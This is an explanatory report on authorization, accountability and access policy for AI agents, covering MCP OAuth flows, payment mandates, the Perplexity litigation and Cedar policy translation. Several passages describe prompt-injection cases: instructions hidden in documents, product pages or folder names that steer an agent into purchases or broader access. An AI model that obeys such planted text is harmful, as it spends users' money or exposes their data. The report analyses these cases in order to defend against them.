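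If the model itself wrote "annual subscription", the hashes will match. Liu and Yu state that their system records harmful output as faithfully as any other, including output that follows an instruction hidden in a document. The system also depends on the operator's software keeping accurate records, and the firm running the credit agent would have a reason to alter them if a customer demanded compensation.

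Liu and Yu's verifier rejected all 27,000 altered records in their main tests. They chose the attacks themselves, as AIP's designers did, and they don't present the result as a measure of security against other attacks.

A signed output identifies the operator but not the process behind the output. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, asks whether an agent ran the model it declared. Special hardware can attest to which model ran. Otherwise, a verifier can run the declared model again on the recorded inputs and compare the results. This works only if the model gives nearly the same answer each time.

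Zhou's Chain Verifiability Theorem states that one unverifiable agent in the middle of a chain breaks end-to-end verification for every agent after it. Suppose nobody can verify the assistant, and it tells the credit agent to buy a subscription. A verifier could rerun the credit agent and confirm that it followed the instruction, but couldn't establish that the declared assistant would have issued that instruction given Maya's request. The credit agent's correct behaviour therefore can't show that the purchase followed from her request.

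This result doesn't affect permissions. The credit agent's token is still valid even if nobody can confirm which model the assistant ran. The theorem matters when an investigator wants to know where in a chain the mistake occurred.

Rerunning a model also gives only statistical assurance. Zhou bounds how often an agent could still be departing from its declared model after passing n checks:

```
ε ≤ 1 − α^(1/n)
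```

Here ε is the rate of departures and α is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. With α set at 5%, an agent that passes 100 independent checks could still be departing from its model about 3% of the time. After 1,000 checks the figure falls to 0.3%. Zhou compared nine models from seven providers and found a 5.8-fold difference in how repeatable they were. Zhou recommends using the most repeatable models in the middle of a chain, which may conflict with a company's wish to use its most capable model there.

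### Evidence of what the user wanted

Signatures on a grant, a handover or an output don't prove that Maya wanted a subscription. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers on AI agent security, finds the same limit. Many of the mechanisms it covers determine whether a type of action is permitted, but not whether the user wants this particular action now.

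Software could compare each subtask with the original request, as SentinelAgent tries to do. Patil argues that unless the language is restricted to a formal grammar, any deterministic program making this comparison will sometimes miss a bad subtask or block a good one. The argument treats a task description somewhat like a computer program, which Patil admits it isn't, so the proof is less rigorous than it may seem. The practical difficulty is still clear, since "Obtain credit information on the supplier" could mean either a single report or a subscription.

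Maya's message to the assistant, with a reliable timestamp, would be better evidence because it would show that she asked for one report. HDP can include such a statement in the signed token, which stops anyone from rewriting it after the dispute begins. A record of what Maya saw on an approval screen would be even stronger evidence if the screen showed the price and length of the subscription. Her approval of a $500 budget that morning is much weaker evidence because it fits both purchases equally well.

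### The bureau's claim against Maya's company

The law doesn't generally treat an AI agent as a person who can make contracts or pay damages. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of US common law, describes computer programs as instrumentalities, or tools, of the people who use them. The credit agent therefore isn't an agent in the legal sense, and the dispute is between the companies.

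Agency law is still a useful comparison. A human agent has actual authority to do what they reasonably believe the principal wants. They have apparent authority if the other side reasonably believes they are authorised and that belief comes from something the principal said or did. If a human assistant carelessly bought the subscription, Maya's company might argue that it never gave actual authority for the purchase. The company could still be bound through apparent authority, and a signed grant of authority to spend up to $500 would be strong evidence for the bureau.

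US legislation on electronic contracts supports the same conclusion. Every state except New York has enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999. Its definition of "electronic agent" is broad enough to include programs that act without a person reviewing each step. Under UETA, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew about the transaction. A party can also prove that an electronic record came from a particular person by showing that a security procedure worked. A valid signature could therefore make it hard for Maya's company to deny that the order was its own.

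UETA offers only limited help with mistakes. It lets an individual cancel in some cases after making an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent, such as typing 10 instead of 1 on a website that gave no chance to correct it. Here the company's own software made the mistake, so the general law of mistake would usually apply. In the United States, that law may release the company if the bureau had reason to know of the error, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable, which is unlikely for a $480 subscription.

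Singapore's Court of Appeal considered a far larger error in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Trading programs on a cryptocurrency platform had made trades at about 250 times the market rate, and the platform reversed them. The court held that the contracts were valid. Because the programs were deterministic, it considered what the programmer knew when writing them, and found that the programmer had not known the other side would be trading by mistake. This test is harder to apply to a language model, since no programmer decided that the credit agent should buy a subscription.

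The signed grant therefore makes it hard for Maya's company to argue that someone else placed the order or that $480 was over the limit, but it doesn't settle whether the bureau should have noticed the mistake. A more detailed record could weaken the bureau's position. If the order arrived with a signed statement that Maya wanted "one credit report", the company could argue that the bureau had reason to know a subscription was wrong, though it's unclear whether a court would expect an automated seller to read the statement. Sellers may therefore prefer credentials that contain only a spending limit, while users benefit from including the purpose.

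The United Nations' UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024) takes a similar approach. If a party's automated system took an action that the party couldn't reasonably have expected, the other side would not be able to rely on it when they knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected. The model law has no legal force until a country adopts it.

### Claims against the companies behind the agents

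The best-known ruling on an AI system's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that customers could apply for a bereavement discount after buying a ticket, which contradicted the airline's policy. Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot said. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal disagreed, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind courts.

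The case supports the general rule that a company is responsible for the software it chooses to use. A delegation record would not have helped Air Canada, because it would have shown more clearly that the airline had authorised its chatbot to answer customers. *Moffatt* provides less guidance on Maya's purchase, where the user's own agent misread a request and the seller did nothing misleading.

Maya's company may want to recover the money from the assistant's provider or the firm that runs the credit agent. The signed grant is of limited use because everyone agrees the purchase was within budget. The company would need to show what Maya asked for, which agent changed "one report" into a subscription, and what each provider had promised. The logs of the agents' instructions would probably matter more than the tokens. A contract that disclaims responsibility for the model's errors could defeat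 the claim even if the logs were perfect.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that responsibility pass up the chain. If the assistant delegates to the credit agent, the assistant would have to verify the credit agent's work and would remain accountable for the whole task. Each agent would pass its evidence to the one above it. This resembles how companies often deal with subcontractors, and it would give Maya's company one firm to hold responsible. But it depends on a contract between the parties at every step, and an assistant that finds the credit agent online at 14:15 may have accepted standard terms that nobody at its provider has read. Zhou's theorem also poses a problem, because the assistant's check is of little use as evidence if nobody can verify the assistant.

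Recent law has done more to prevent companies from blaming AI than to divide responsibility among them. California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still raise other defences, such as disputing causation or arguing that others were at fault. The assistant's provider couldn't argue that the model acted on its own, but it could argue that Maya's request was unclear.

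In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let the plaintiff pursue a claim that Workday, whose software screens job applicants, had acted as an agent of the employers that used it. In May 2025 the court preliminarily allowed the age-discrimination claims to proceed as a collective action. Under this theory, the agent is Workday, a company that can be sued, not its software. The case is about discrimination law, so it doesn't establish that the provider of a purchasing assistant is liable for an unwanted subscription.

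The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, but the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It covers death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use professionally. It doesn't cover purely financial losses such as the $480, so a European company in Maya's position would still have to rely mainly on its contracts.

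## Getting other organisations to accept the credential

A seller can refuse an order from Maya's assistant before any question of liability comes up. Suppose the assistant asks a supplier's order portal for a delivery date, using a token that names Maya and the assistant and permits reading orders. The supplier can check the signature with the public key of Maya's company, but this shows only that the signer had the matching private key. The supplier still needs a reason to believe that the key belongs to the company, that the company identifies its staff properly, and that Maya may see these orders.

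### Reasons to trust an issuer

Inside Maya's company, the file service and the assistant rely on the same login system, so getting the credential accepted is hardly a problem. A shared identity provider can also work across organisations. If the supplier accepts Google logins and Maya has a Google account, the supplier can recognise her without dealing with her employer. It would still have to link that account to a customer and work out which orders the customer may see.

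A customer and a supplier that use different providers can make an agreement. The supplier records the address and public keys of the customer's provider, and accepts its tokens only for the customer's staff. This is secure but slow to set up. If 40 customers each dealt with the same 40 suppliers, they would need 1,600 agreements. Some industries and universities reduce the work with a federation, whose members accept common rules and a common list of keys.

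A supplier can check a verifiable credential without contacting the employer, but anyone can create a key and sign the statement "this agent acts for our purchasing staff". The supplier therefore needs a list of issuers it recognises, which somebody has to maintain. It also needs a way to find out whether a credential has been cancelled.

### How an agent connects to a service it has not met

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) mostly avoids the need for a service to accept tokens from unfamiliar issuers. The service directs the agent to an authorization server that the service already trusts, and that server issues a new token once the user has logged in.

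The current specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), dates from 28 July 2026 and requires authorization servers to implement OAuth 2.1, a draft update to OAuth 2.0 that adds newer security practices. A service offers its tools through an MCP server. WorkOS, which sells login software, describes this server as the resource server and the agent, or the application that hosts it, as the client. If the supplier ran an MCP server, the assistant would connect as follows.

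1. The assistant sends a request without a token. The MCP server refuses it and returns the address of a short public file.
2. The file lists the authorization servers that issue tokens for this MCP server. The assistant chooses one and downloads its description, which includes the addresses for logins and token requests.
3. The assistant identifies itself with a web address. At that address, its developer publishes a Client ID Metadata Document, which gives the program's name and the addresses to which a browser may return after login. The authorization server downloads and checks this document.
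4. The assistant opens the login page in Maya's browser. Its request states which MCP server the token is for and includes a hash of a random secret. Maya logs in and approves the access.
5. The browser returns to the assistant with an authorization code and the identifier of the server that issued it. The assistant confirms that this is the server it chose in step 2.
6. The assistant exchanges the code and the random secret for an access token that only this MCP server should accept. A thief who intercepted the code would not have the secret.
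7. The assistant sends the token with each request, and the MCP server checks that it is the intended recipient.

The check in step 5 matters because an agent may deal with dozens of authorization servers, and a malicious one could trick it into handing over a code from an honest server. *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook* lists issuer validation among the changes in July.

The same revision deprecated Dynamic Client Registration, the source of the anonymous clients that South warned about, but servers may still offer it. The specification recommends metadata documents but doesn't require them, and they depend on an IETF draft, so agents will still encounter services that use older methods. Parecki (2025), in *Client Registration and Enterprise Management in the November 2025 MCP Authorization Spec*, describes months of work to make authorization suitable for large companies as well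 as hobbyists.

A metadata document links a client to a web domain, so the supplier has somewhere to start when investigating a problem. The link doesn't show that the software is safe, since anyone can buy a domain. It is also weaker for an assistant on Maya's laptop, because another program there could present the same web address as its identifier and receive the code at a local return address.

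The procedure also assumes that Maya has an account with the supplier. If she doesn't, it stops at step 4, regardless of her employer's credential. MCP gives an agent a standard way to find the right login page, but the supplier still has to decide whom to admit.

An assistant on a long job often needs more access than it first requested. For example, it may need to change an order after reading the delivery date. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, explains that under the July revision a client asking for more access should keep the scopes it requested earlier. This prevents the new token from breaking work in progress. But the token's access then tends to grow during a job, even if the assistant no longer needs its original permissions.

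### Letting the employer's identity provider decide

Under the basic MCP procedure, Maya approves each service herself, and her company may not know which ones she has connected. The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, marketed as Cross App Access, gives the decision to the company's identity provider. (A JWT is a common format for signed tokens.) Suppose staff already log in to an outside project-tracking service through that provider.

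1. Maya logs in to the assistant through the identity provider, and the assistant receives an ID token.
2. The assistant sends the ID token back to the provider and asks for an assertion addressed to the tracking service's authorization server.
3. The provider checks the company's policy on whether this assistant may use the tracking service for Maya, and with which scopes. If the policy allows it, the provider returns a signed assertion that expires soon afterwards.
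4. The assistant sends the assertion to the tracking service's authorization server. That server checks the signature, the intended recipient and the client, and finds Maya's account.
5. The server applies its own rules and issues its own access token.

Maya sees no consent screen for the tracking service. Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026) describes Cross App Access as moving authorization from the individual to the organisation. That suits company data, which Maya usually has no right to share on her own. It also means an administrator could approve an assistant for everyone, even if Maya would have kept it out of her own project.

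The grant is still an IETF draft, and NIST listed it among emerging standards in August 2026. Auth0 says it was added to MCP in November 2025. According to a developer's blog post, rohitraj.tech's *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (2026), MCP released Enterprise-Managed Authorization on 18 June 2026, a feature that uses the grant to give access to every approved server at login.

The tracking service accepts the assertion because it already trusts the company's provider for ordinary logins. Cross App Access extends that existing agreement to agents. It would not help with a supplier the assistant found this morning, or with Maya's own shopping at home. To cancel access, the company can immediately stop the provider from issuing new assertions, but existing access tokens for the tracking service may work until they expire.

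### What a payment mandate shows a merchant

A shop can accept Maya's card without knowing her or her bank, because the shop and the bank each have contracts that bind them to the card network's rules. Protocols for agent payments build on this existing arrangement, which the supplier's order portal lacks.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, uses signed statements called mandates. Suppose Maya asks the assistant to buy a document scanner for no more than $400. If she is present at the purchase, the shop signs the cart, including the price, and she reviews it on a trusted screen before her device signs it too. The first version of AP2 calls the result a Cart Mandate. If she expects to be away, she signs an Intent Mandate beforehand that describes what she wants and sets limits and an expiry time. A separate Payment Mandate shows the card network and the bank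 that an agent took part and whether Maya was present.

Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, introduced in 2026 and developed with Google, links three signatures when the user is absent. First, the card issuer or another credential provider signs a credential that ties a key to Maya. Maya then uses that key to sign the limits and name the agent's key. Finally, the agent signs the particular purchase. Verifiable Intent also uses selective disclosure, which lets the shop check the order and the network check the payment without either needing to see everything.

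| What the merchant wants to know | Maya signed this cart | Maya signed limits in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Did someone with Maya's key approve this exact purchase? | Yes | No |
| Is the purchase within her limits? | She approved the price directly | Yes, for limits that software can check |
| Is this the scanner she wanted? | Strong evidence | Depends on how precise her description was |
| Has she spent the same $400 elsewhere? | Not shown | Not shown |
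| Does her employer allow her to buy it? | Not shown | Not shown |

The weakest point is the description in an advance mandate. Suppose hidden text on a product page leads the assistant to choose a poor scanner at $399. The price is within the limit, all the signatures are genuine, and the shop has no sign that anything went wrong. The shop's software could check a description like "a scanner that feeds 50 pages automatically", but not "a good scanner". AP2 allows a merchant that is unsure to ask for Maya's confirmation, which produces much better evidence but brings back the interruption the advance mandate was meant to avoid.

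As with the two $400 grants to sub-agents, no single shop can see the total, so the card network or Maya's bank has to keep track of it. Nobody can see all the requests to read files or change orders across unrelated companies, so if mandates succeed in payments, that would not show that the same design works elsewhere.

### Sign-ins, tracking and enforcement

If Maya's assistant uses ten MCP services, she may have to log in ten times, and again when a grant expires or the assistant needs wider access. NIST warns that frequent requests train people to click "allow" without reading. Attackers already exploit this habit by sending login notifications until the victim accepts one. MCP also has a feature called elicitation for requesting more information from the user during a task. NIST points out that it could be used to request a password, although MCP's guidance warns against this. A user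 who has already answered ten legitimate prompts is more likely to provide the password.

Cross App Access removes most of these prompts, but the identity provider then learns more about the agent's activity. If access tokens last an hour and the provider has to approve each replacement, an assistant that uses ten services for twelve hours sends the provider about 120 requests. The provider's log would show which services the assistant used and roughly when, though not which files it read. An employer probably wants this record for audits, but a consumer may not want one large technology company to know that their agent contacted a clinic, a bank and a divorce lawyer on the same afternoon.

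Credentials that a service can verify without contacting the issuer reduce this tracking. But two services can still compare records if the assistant shows the same identifier to both. If a service checks for cancellation with a live query, the issuer also learns that someone is using Maya's credential. Services can instead download a list covering many credentials, but a cancelled credential will then keep working until the next download. For Maya's work, the employer's provider seems the better choice, since the employer already has a right to most of the information. The case for offline credentials is stronger in private life.

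All of these methods depend on the receiving service to enforce the limits. Maya's company can sign a token that permits only reading orders, but if the supplier's software checks only the signature and not the scope, the assistant can change orders too. Likewise, the recipient check in step 7 has no effect if the MCP server skips it.

Maya's company can't inspect the supplier's software, but it can use a test account to send requests that the supplier ought to refuse. It can also use its own gateway to block any outgoing request to change an order. Neither measure helps if the supplier is dishonest. NIST also mentions AuthZEN, a specification that standardises how services query an outside policy engine about access. Smaller services could then use a well-tested engine instead of writing their own checks, although they would still have to send it every request and enforce its decisions.

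### When the user consents and the service refuses

A service may not want the agent at all. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop from a customer's logged-in Amazon account. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon alleged that the assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent and that its access broke Amazon's terms of service.

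On 9 March 2026 a federal district court in California granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. It found that Amazon was likely to win because Amazon had not authorised the access, whether or not its customers had. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the injunction on 4 August. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) explain in a legal alert that the appeals court held Amazon was unlikely to succeed under either the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or California's equivalent.

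The appeals court reasoned that Perplexity's users, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's site. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports that this was the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms. The reasoning may depend on how the software works. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the court's description of an assistant that takes screenshots of the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives navigation instructions. That description is a poorer fit for an agent that runs entirely on its provider's servers while the user is asleep.

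In August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling. The court left it in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law, and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. At a hearing on 20 November, the district judge indicated that at least one claim about the conduct of Perplexity's employees might be viable. On 1 December, the judge dismissed part of the amended case but let claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, according to Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026).

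The courts have therefore not finally decided whether Perplexity may shop on Amazon for its users. At least within the Ninth Circuit, the August ruling makes it harder to treat an agent like Comet's as a hacker when its user has consented. It doesn't require Amazon to serve agents, and it doesn't decide whether a customer or an agent's provider has broken a contract.

Amazon can also refuse by technical means, and on 20 September it began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined a request to remove Amazon from the product. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's complaints that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta said at Muse's launch that the agent can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. That may protect a password from the model, but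 Amazon still receives a request that looks like the customer's own.

A delegated credential would address Amazon's complaint about identification. But Amazon also wants agents to respect a service's decision not to take part, and a credential that identifies the agent makes that decision easier to enforce. This gives agent providers a reason to keep impersonating users, because a service might block an agent that identifies itself but fail to detect one posing as a user.

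Services also have commercial reasons to refuse agents. Amazon objects that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages, and Perplexity says that Amazon wants shoppers to see advertising. Better tokens can't settle that conflict, so wider use of delegated credentials probably depends on services offering identified agents something useful, such as reliable access to prices and orders, or on lawmakers limiting when services may refuse them.

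### NIST's project

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) wants to show organisations how to use existing identity standards for agents. In a February 2026 concept paper, it asked for comments on a possible project by 2 April, according to ExecutiveGov. Galluzzo (2026) still describes this as a planned project in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session listed for 10 November.

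The centre has since posted a summary of the comments to an online resource hub, and now takes feedback on a rolling basis. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, uses "SI" for "super intelligence", the term that a September executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI. The more than 600 responses show considerable interest, but the number does not indicate how many respondents agreed on a solution.

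NIST's August blog post drew on the same comments and found a divide between companies and consumers. A company can register its own agents and choose their credentials. An online shop has little or no control over its customers' agents and may not be able to tell the agents from people, especially if customers share their passwords with them. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is looking at authenticators for agents that would be bound to a user's identity, but NIST says this work is at an early stage. NIST also expects people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is just as easy.

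The ten principles that Booth and three co-authors published on 27 October are meant for both enterprise and consumer settings. According to Biometric Update's summary, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and minimal, temporary, revocable access. NIST plans demonstrations in both settings with commercially available products, and then a practice guide with example designs and build details. The consumer demonstrations will be the harder test, because a laboratory can configure both the agent and the shop to cooperate, but Amazon and Meta have not agreed to cooperate.

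## What it means to turn a sentence into an access rule

Once a service accepts the assistant's credential, it still needs rules for deciding whether to allow each request. Maya stated her rules in a sentence: the assistant may read and write in the projectAlpha folders but not in the financial ones. A policy engine can't apply that sentence until it is rewritten in a form the engine accepts.

South and colleagues propose using a language model for the rewriting, in three steps:

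1. The user writes the permission in ordinary language.
2. A language model translates it into a structured policy. This may be in a general policy language or in the one the service already uses, such as a database's own access rules. In their example, the model lists the projectAlpha resources and explicitly denies access to financials2023.
3. The user reviews the policy, corrects it if necessary and finalises it.

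The translator could be the assistant or an AI system run by the file service, which would know the folders better. Each service needs its own translation, because its policies refer to its own files and actions. The model has no role in enforcement after step 3. South and colleagues leave for future work how to check the translation and how reliable it is.

### Why the model doesn't apply the sentence itself

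South and colleagues consider letting a model judge every request from a sentence like Maya's too unreliable as the only control, although it would be simpler and they see its appeal for users who can't write formal rules. Terms such as "sensitive data" and "private emails" change meaning with context, and a model may resolve conflicting instructions in different ways. An attacker can also influence the model through the text it reads. Nor can an auditor check a model's future judgements line by line, as they could when comparing two versions of a structured policy.

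The model can still mistranslate the sentence, but someone can inspect the result before the assistant has access. Translation is also open to attack. To find financials2023, the model has to read folder names, and a colleague could create a folder whose name contains an instruction to grant wider access. South and colleagues warn that prompt injection could produce a policy that grants more access than the user intended. They suggest keeping permission instructions separate from ordinary chat, which makes an attack less likely but not impossible.

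The main argument for using a model for enforcement is that some permissions depend on meaning. South and colleagues give the example of an agent that may summarise public documents but must not reveal confidential metrics. Suppose Maya says that the status report must not reveal the project's profit margin, which appears in one of the plans. The assistant needs that plan to write the report. The policy engine receives the same request whether or not the report contains the margin, because the agent, the action and the file are the same. A filter could search for the exact figure, but it would miss a paraphrase such as "we keep about a fifth of the price".

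This is a good reason to use a model alongside the rules, but not in place of them. If the model can refuse requests that the rules permit, but can't permit requests that they deny, its mistakes can't widen the assistant's access. It might block a harmless report or overlook a disguised margin, but it couldn't give the assistant access to the salary list.

### When a translation is correct

A request to a policy engine has four parts: who is asking, the action, the resource, and the context, such as the time or the user the agent is acting for. A policy gives every possible request an answer of permit or deny. Let P be the set of requests that the policy permits, and I the set that the user intended to permit. The translation is correct if the two sets are equal. Otherwise there are two kinds of error:

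```
over-permission  = P \ I    (permitted but not intended)
under-permission = I \ P    (intended but not permitted)
```

Under this definition, two policies that look different are equally correct if they permit the same requests. A policy can also be valid code and still be wrong. *RAISE* (Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) reports a test in which leading models almost always wrote valid policies but fully captured the requirements only about a third of the time.

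Suppose there are 1,000 possible requests and Maya intends to permit 100 of them. The policy permits 105, of which 97 are among those she intended:

| | Intended | Not intended | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted | 97 | 8 | 105 |
| Denied | 3 | 892 | 895 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The policy handles 989 of 1,000 requests correctly, so it is 98.9% accurate. It also grants eight requests it should deny, or 7.6% of everything it permits, and one of them could be a request to read the salary list. A policy that denied everything would be 90% accurate. Adding 99,000 requests for unrelated files, all correctly denied, would raise the first policy's accuracy to 99.989%, but it would still grant the same eight unwanted requests.

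It is therefore better to report under-permission and over-permission separately. Under-permission usually becomes obvious when the assistant can't finish a job, but over-permission produces no error message, so it may go unnoticed until an agent uses the access.

The definition assumes that Maya has a settled intention for every request, but she never considered whether invoices are financial. *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) allows for undecided cases by setting two bounds. A policy must permit every request in the "floor" and may permit others only if they are in the "ceiling". Reading invoices would be in the ceiling but not the floor until Maya decided. Software can prove that a policy stays within these bounds, but if the person reviewing them approves a wrong one, the proof won't show that the policy matches what Maya intended.

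People may also disagree about what a sentence means. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) report that two people who independently classified the same requirements, for example as permissions or prohibitions, didn't agree on every sentence. Their agreement score, Cohen's kappa, was 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. So a translation may be reasonable even if it differs from one expert's answer.

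### Maya's sentence in Cedar

Cedar is an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services, whose design Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues describe in *Cedar* (2024). Its syntax resembles natural language, according to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), which should help a user who has to review a policy. Maya's sentence might become:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"assistant-7f3",
  action in [Action::"read", Action::"write"],
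  resource in Folder::"projectAlpha"
)
when { context.user == User::"maya" };

forbid (
  principal == Agent::"assistant-7f3",
  action,
  resource in Folder::"financials2023"
);
```

- **permit** begins a rule that grants access.
- **principal ==** limits the rule to requests from Maya's assistant.
- **action in** limits it to reading and writing.
- **resource in** covers the projectAlpha folder and everything inside it, at any depth.
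- **when** adds a condition, here that the assistant is acting for Maya. The file service would take her name from the token.
- **forbid** begins a rule that takes access away. It again names the assistant.
- **action** on its own means any action.
- The last **resource in** covers financials2023 and everything inside it.

Cedar permits a request only if at least one "permit" rule matches and no "forbid" rule does. The assistant can therefore read a project plan but not the salary list, which matches both rules. It can't read another project's files either, because no rule permits that.

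If the file service treated Maya as the principal and mentioned the assistant only in the context, a company rule that gives Maya access to all her folders would match the assistant's requests too. The "permit" rule above would then add nothing, and only "forbid" rules would limit the assistant.

A spelling mistake could also remove the protection. If the translator wrote "financial2023" without the "s", no file would be in a folder with that name, so the "forbid" rule would never match. Cedar's validator checks policies against a schema, which describes the types of things in the system and their attributes. The schema doesn't list individual folders, so the validator would accept the misspelt name.

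### Two meanings of "financial"

Suppose a colleague saves a spreadsheet called budget-draft in the plans folder. Maya's sentence mentions financial folders, so one defensible reading is that only the location of a file matters. She may equally have meant to keep financial information away from the assistant, and used the folder as a convenient way to describe it. The policy above follows the location. A policy based on content could replace its "forbid" rule with this one:

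```
forbid (
  principal == Agent::"assistant-7f3",
  action,
  resource
)
when { resource has label && resource.label == "financial" };
```

The two policies give different answers:

| File the assistant asks to read | Policy based on location | Policy based on labels |
|---|---|---|
| budget-draft in the plans folder, labelled "financial" | permit | deny |
| Meeting-room list in financials2023, labelled "general" | deny | permit |
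| Salary file in a new financials2024 folder, labelled "financial" | permit | deny |
| Salary file in financials2024, no label | permit | permit |

The location policy permits all of projectAlpha except one named folder, so if someone creates financials2024 inside projectAlpha next January, the assistant automatically gets access to it. The structured OAuth request discussed earlier would exclude any new folder because it listed only the permitted ones. South and colleagues call this problem contextual drift, in which an instruction becomes outdated as resources or tasks change. Similarly, if a colleague moves the salary list into the plans folder, the assistant can read it even though nobody has edited the policy.

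An administrator could reduce this risk by creating a group for all financial folders and naming that group in the "forbid" rule. Cedar lets a folder have more than one parent, so financials2024 could belong to both projectAlpha and the financial group. Someone would still have to add each new financial folder to the group.

The label policy includes the test "resource has label" because reading a missing label causes an error, and Cedar's engine skips any rule that produces an error, according to its documentation. Without the test, the engine would skip the "forbid" rule for an unlabelled file and permit the request. Cedar's validator can catch the missing test if the schema marks the label as optional. But even with the test, the "forbid" rule doesn't apply to unlabelled files, so the "permit" rule still lets the assistant read them.

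A safer version replaces the last line with:

```
unless { resource has label && resource.label == "general" };
```

The assistant may then open only project files that someone has marked as general. This protects the unlabelled salary file, but it also blocks every unlabelled project plan. If most files have no label, the assistant can do very little until someone labels them.

### Other failures of translation

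Whole phrases can be ambiguous, as can single words such as "financial". Vatsa and colleagues describe a music app where band members may download tracks, and "the producer may also download any track". Most readers would read this as a separate permission for the producer, but a translator could require the person to be both a band member and the producer. South and colleagues' own example excludes "the folders with financial folders". Applied literally to Maya's files, that would exclude projectAlpha itself, because it contains financials2023.

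Exceptions cause a different type of error. Zhou and colleagues describe a company that lets its finance managers make payments during business hours only. Managers can normally pay only approved invoices, but a request from the company network is exempt from that second condition. A translator that writes the network exception as a separate rule changes the logic:

```
intended:  business hours AND (approved invoice OR company network)
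mistaken:  (business hours AND approved invoice) OR company network
```

Under the mistaken version, a manager on the company network can issue a payment at 23:00. The exception was meant to remove only the need for an approved invoice, but it also removes the limit on hours. The error is hard to see because each rule looks reasonable by itself.

Permissions from different people may also conflict. Suppose the finance director says the assistant may read financials2023 to summarise last year's budget. A translator could add a "permit" rule, but the existing "forbid" rule would override it, and the assistant would receive an ordinary denial. That is the safer result, but neither Maya nor the director chose it. Vatsa and colleagues send such conflicts back for review rather than let the engine's default resolve them unnoticed.

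Sometimes the system has no term for what the user means. If the file service doesn't store labels, nobody can write the label policy. A translator may then choose the nearest available term. In the music example, if the schema records only the role "band member", the resulting rule would let members of any band download an album. The correct rule needs a schema that connects each track to its album, its band and that band's members. Habib and colleagues describe a faulty translation that gives a user access to a patient's whole record when the original sentence allowed access only to the medical identifier. Tests of the policy's structure don't detect this error, because the policy is well formed. A system that treats each record as a single resource couldn't express the narrower permission.

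The last type of failure comes from what the user didn't mention. Maya's sentence doesn't cover deleting files, using other agents or when the permission ends. Cedar denies whatever no rule permits, so this policy blocks deletion if the service treats it as separate from writing, and it gives the invoice agent no access. But the policy has no end date, so it stays in force until someone removes it, even if each token lasts only an hour. Vatsa and colleagues' system asks the reviewer whether a list of permitted cases is complete when the text doesn't make this clear. Maya would then have a few extra questions to answer before the assistant starts work.

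### What the policy languages can express and prove

Three other languages are often used for comparison. Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, an open-source policy engine. XACML, available since 2003, is a standard written in XML. Next Generation Access Control (NGAC), which NIST supports, stores a policy as a graph of users, resources and the connections between them. All four can express Maya's rule about folders, but they differ in the conditions they can handle and in what a tool can verify about the resulting policy.

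| Language | Condition such as "before 18:00" | What a tool can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes | Whether two policies ever give different answers |
| Rego | Yes | No method can compare every pair of policies |
| XACML | Yes | Comparisons for parts of the language |
| NGAC | Not directly | Who can use a resource, and which resources a user can use |

Cedar's designers left out features that would make policies hard to analyse, so a tool can translate Cedar policies into logical formulas and give them to a solver, a program that looks for a case that satisfies them all. Maya's company could use one to check whether the assistant can ever write to a file in financials2023. The solver would either prove that it can't or return a request that would be allowed, which would expose the misspelt folder name. In tests by Cutler and colleagues, checking whether rewritten policies still permitted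 the same requests took 75.1 milliseconds on average. The solver can't detect that Maya also meant to protect budget-draft unless someone includes that in the question.

Cedar conditions can cover more than files. AWS's AgentCore documentation, *Understanding Cedar policies*, explains that a rule can test the details of an agent's tool call and information from its OAuth token. A rule could therefore permit a payment tool only for amounts under $500.

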